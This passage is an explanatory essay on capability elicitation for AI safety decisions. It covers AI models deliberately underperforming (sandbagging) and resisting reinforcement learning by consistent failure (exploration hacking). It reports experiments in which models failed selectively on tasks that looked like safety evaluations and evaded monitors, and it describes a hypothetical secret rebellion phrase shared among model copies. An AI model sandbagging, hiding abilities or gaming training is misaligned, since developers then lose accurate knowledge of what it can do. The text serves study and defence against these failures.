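Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma_R$ measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the attempts.

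If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this is about 94% when $p$ is 30%, and 0.8% when $p$ is 0.1%. Even 0.8% may be enough in a long training run, since each success makes later ones more likely. A model therefore has to fail almost every time to resist training.

Carlsmith also discusses why a model might not risk sandbagging. If people know how to do a task, they can train the model on correct examples, and this training doesn't depend on what the model tries. It might also change the model's goals, which the model may want to avoid. So the model should hold back only on tasks it is confident nobody can demonstrate, and it may not know which ones those are, especially if people have other AI models to help them. Carlsmith points out that in this story the model's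 uncertainty, rather than the power of training, prevents sandbagging.

In some cases, a model could be quite sure that it can withhold an answer. One critic imagines that copies of a model share a secret phrase that tells them to rebel. Finding the phrase is a checkable task, because people could test a suggested phrase by seeing whether it makes another copy misbehave. But no person knows the phrase, and the model can easily avoid producing it in training.

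Critics also complain that the hypothesis is empty until someone defines "capable". If a model counts as capable whenever a little fine-tuning would make it succeed, the hypothesis is little more than the tautology that people can train a model to do what they can train it to do.

One suggested fix uses a different standard for each half of the hypothesis. A model is capable of a task if it *would* do it after training on up to 1,000 demonstrations by people who know how, even if no such people exist. Developers can get the model to do the task if they actually try, with a large effort such as 1% of the model's original training budget, and succeed. The hypothesis could then be false, because a way to check the model's work and a lot of computing power might not make up for missing demonstrations.

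This repair makes the hypothesis less useful in practice. A developer could spend 1% of the original budget on a few important abilities, but not on each of a thousand. Cheaper attempts will sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, such as poor data. Training against sandbagging on ten kinds of task might not stop it on the others, because a model could learn to hold back only where doing so matters most.

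### Models that avoid exploring

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested the objection about reinforcement learning. A model is "exploration hacking" if it deliberately changes its exploration, the variety of things it tries during training, in order to influence what it learns. The researchers made versions of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, that held back on certain tasks, then used GRPO to try to restore the ability.

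How well the models resisted training depended on how the researchers had made them hold back. On a test of writing code for graphics chips, a model that had only been prompted to do badly recovered within 100 training steps, while one that had been trained to do badly resisted for more than 500.

Answering consistently also helped a model resist training. On multiple-choice questions about biology, one version aimed for a wrong answer 95% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 25% to over 50% under GRPO. Another version picked the shortest answer 80% of the time, and its accuracy didn't rise. Jang and colleagues explain that a fixed rule tends to produce the same answer on every attempt, which leaves no difference in reward to learn from. Resistance was harder on programming tasks that gave partial credit, because two bad programs may pass different numbers of tests.

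Another version resisted selectively, writing faulty code only when it saw a sign that a task came from a safety evaluation. It passed about 20% of test cases in those tasks, compared with 65% in others. Reinforcement learning barely improved its performance on the safety tasks, while performance on the others stayed high. To a developer who looked only at the safety tasks, the model would have seemed unable to learn to program better.

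Training on correct examples did restore the selective model's programming performance, within about 100 steps, even though the examples came from a smaller model. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues found that a single correct example restored the performance of their sandbaggers. Demonstrations overcome this kind of resistance where rewards fail, but they exist only if somebody can do the task, or something close to it, so the blue banana remains the hard case.

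The experiments show that a model can resist reinforcement learning, but not how likely this is, since the researchers built the resistance in and tested only one family of models and one training method. Jang and colleagues therefore also examined leading models that nobody had trained to resist. When told only that they were in training, these models rarely reasoned about avoiding it. When the prompt also encouraged them to think strategically and supplied a plan for doing badly, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45.

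In another test, 12 models could learn about their training by reading files. Even when the files contained the least information, a language model judge counted 17.9% of runs as exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously. The files did draw the models' attention to their training, but a real developer's files might do the same. None of these tests trained the models, so they can't show whether any model would have kept resisting.

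Redwood Research's analysis suggests that the main worry is a model that holds back on only a few tasks. A model that held back on research in general would face "an army of ML engineers" trying to make it better at research, but one that held back on a few tasks might escape their attention. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on a random five and tests it on the rest. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, training has a 50% chance of missing it. If it holds back on three, the chance of missing all of them is 8%. Hiding fewer abilities is therefore safer for the model, unless people know roughly how well it should do and notice the gap.

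### Upper and lower bounds in safety decisions

Someone who decides whether to release a model needs to know whether it could reach some dangerous level of performance, $D$. Let $C(e)$ be the best performance that people can get from the model with elicitation $e$. If the testers' elicitation is at least as good as that of later users in every respect, then

$$C(e_{\text{users}})\leq C(e_{\text{testers}})$$

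A genuine success at level $D$ shows that the model can reach that level. Never seeing the model reach $D$ is reassuring only if the testers have elicited its best and the inequality holds. The testers may be ahead of a determined attacker in one way and behind in another, for example if they have a version without refusals but less computing power. Their failure then sets no upper bound on what the attacker could do.

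Redwood Research proposes comparing the labour and skills of a model's testers with those of the people who might misuse it. A hundred full-time testers probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and are probably better at drawing out its abilities. But they can't match everyone who will ever study the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond if the results get worse, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

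Before OpenAI released downloadable models in 2025, its researchers tried to make one dangerous, as a hostile user might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned it on data from dangerous fields, trained it to use tools such as a web browser, and let it choose the best of several answers. Overall, it scored below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. This is much stronger evidence of a model's limits than the failures of a model that nobody has tried to make dangerous, but it still depends on the model not resisting the training. Jang and colleagues based one of their experiments on this procedure, and their selective model resisted the reinforcement learning.

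In their 2026 statements, developers differ in how well they distinguish between success and failure as evidence of capability. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks testers who make claims about capability to use the strongest credible set-up that "a capable user would reasonably use". That is close to the inequality above, though an attacker may go beyond reasonable use.

OpenAI's August update for GPT-5.6 overstates what its method shows when it describes testing at the maximum reasoning effort as a way "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This setting may give the highest score among the reasoning settings users can choose, but a better harness or further training could raise that score. AISI's description of its own results as "a floor, not a ceiling" is more accurate.

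OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be below its "Critical" level of cyber risk and reported that, in testing, GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. Better elicitation could overturn that judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model, Astra, meets the Critical threshold, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This judgement is harder to overturn, because if the successes behind it are genuine, no later test can show that Astra lacks the ability. One success wouldn't have been enough to support it, though, because the threshold covers "many" systems.

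When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, the released model refused. Anthropic therefore also tested a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals, and found it well below the level needed. This rules out refusals as the main explanation for the poor result, but not an inadequate harness or sandbagging.

Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 directly for sandbagging. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company had another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities and look for refusals, deliberate mistakes or signs that the model had considered either. This can catch a model that reveals its plans in the transcript. But OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform and evade monitoring, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Although OpenAI has seen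 this mainly when it pushed the model to hide, a transcript with no signs of sandbagging is weaker evidence if the model could have hidden them.

Developers can check a model's test results against its ordinary work without relying on its reasoning. If a model regularly does work for customers that it fails to do in a test, the test has underestimated it. The selective model built by Jang and colleagues would fail this check, because it did much better at ordinary programming than at tasks that looked like safety evaluations. Anthropic's survey of its own staff about Opus 4.6 could serve a similar purpose, since researchers might notice if the model did better work for them than its scores suggested. A badly built test could also cause the gap, so a developer would have to fix the test and rerun it before suspecting the model.

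Customers' incentives work well for bringing out a model's best at programming and research, because companies have a great deal of this work and want it done well. They work badly for building weapons or running influence campaigns, because few customers have a legitimate use for these skills and the released model usually refuses to help. Developers have to bring out the model's best at those tasks themselves.
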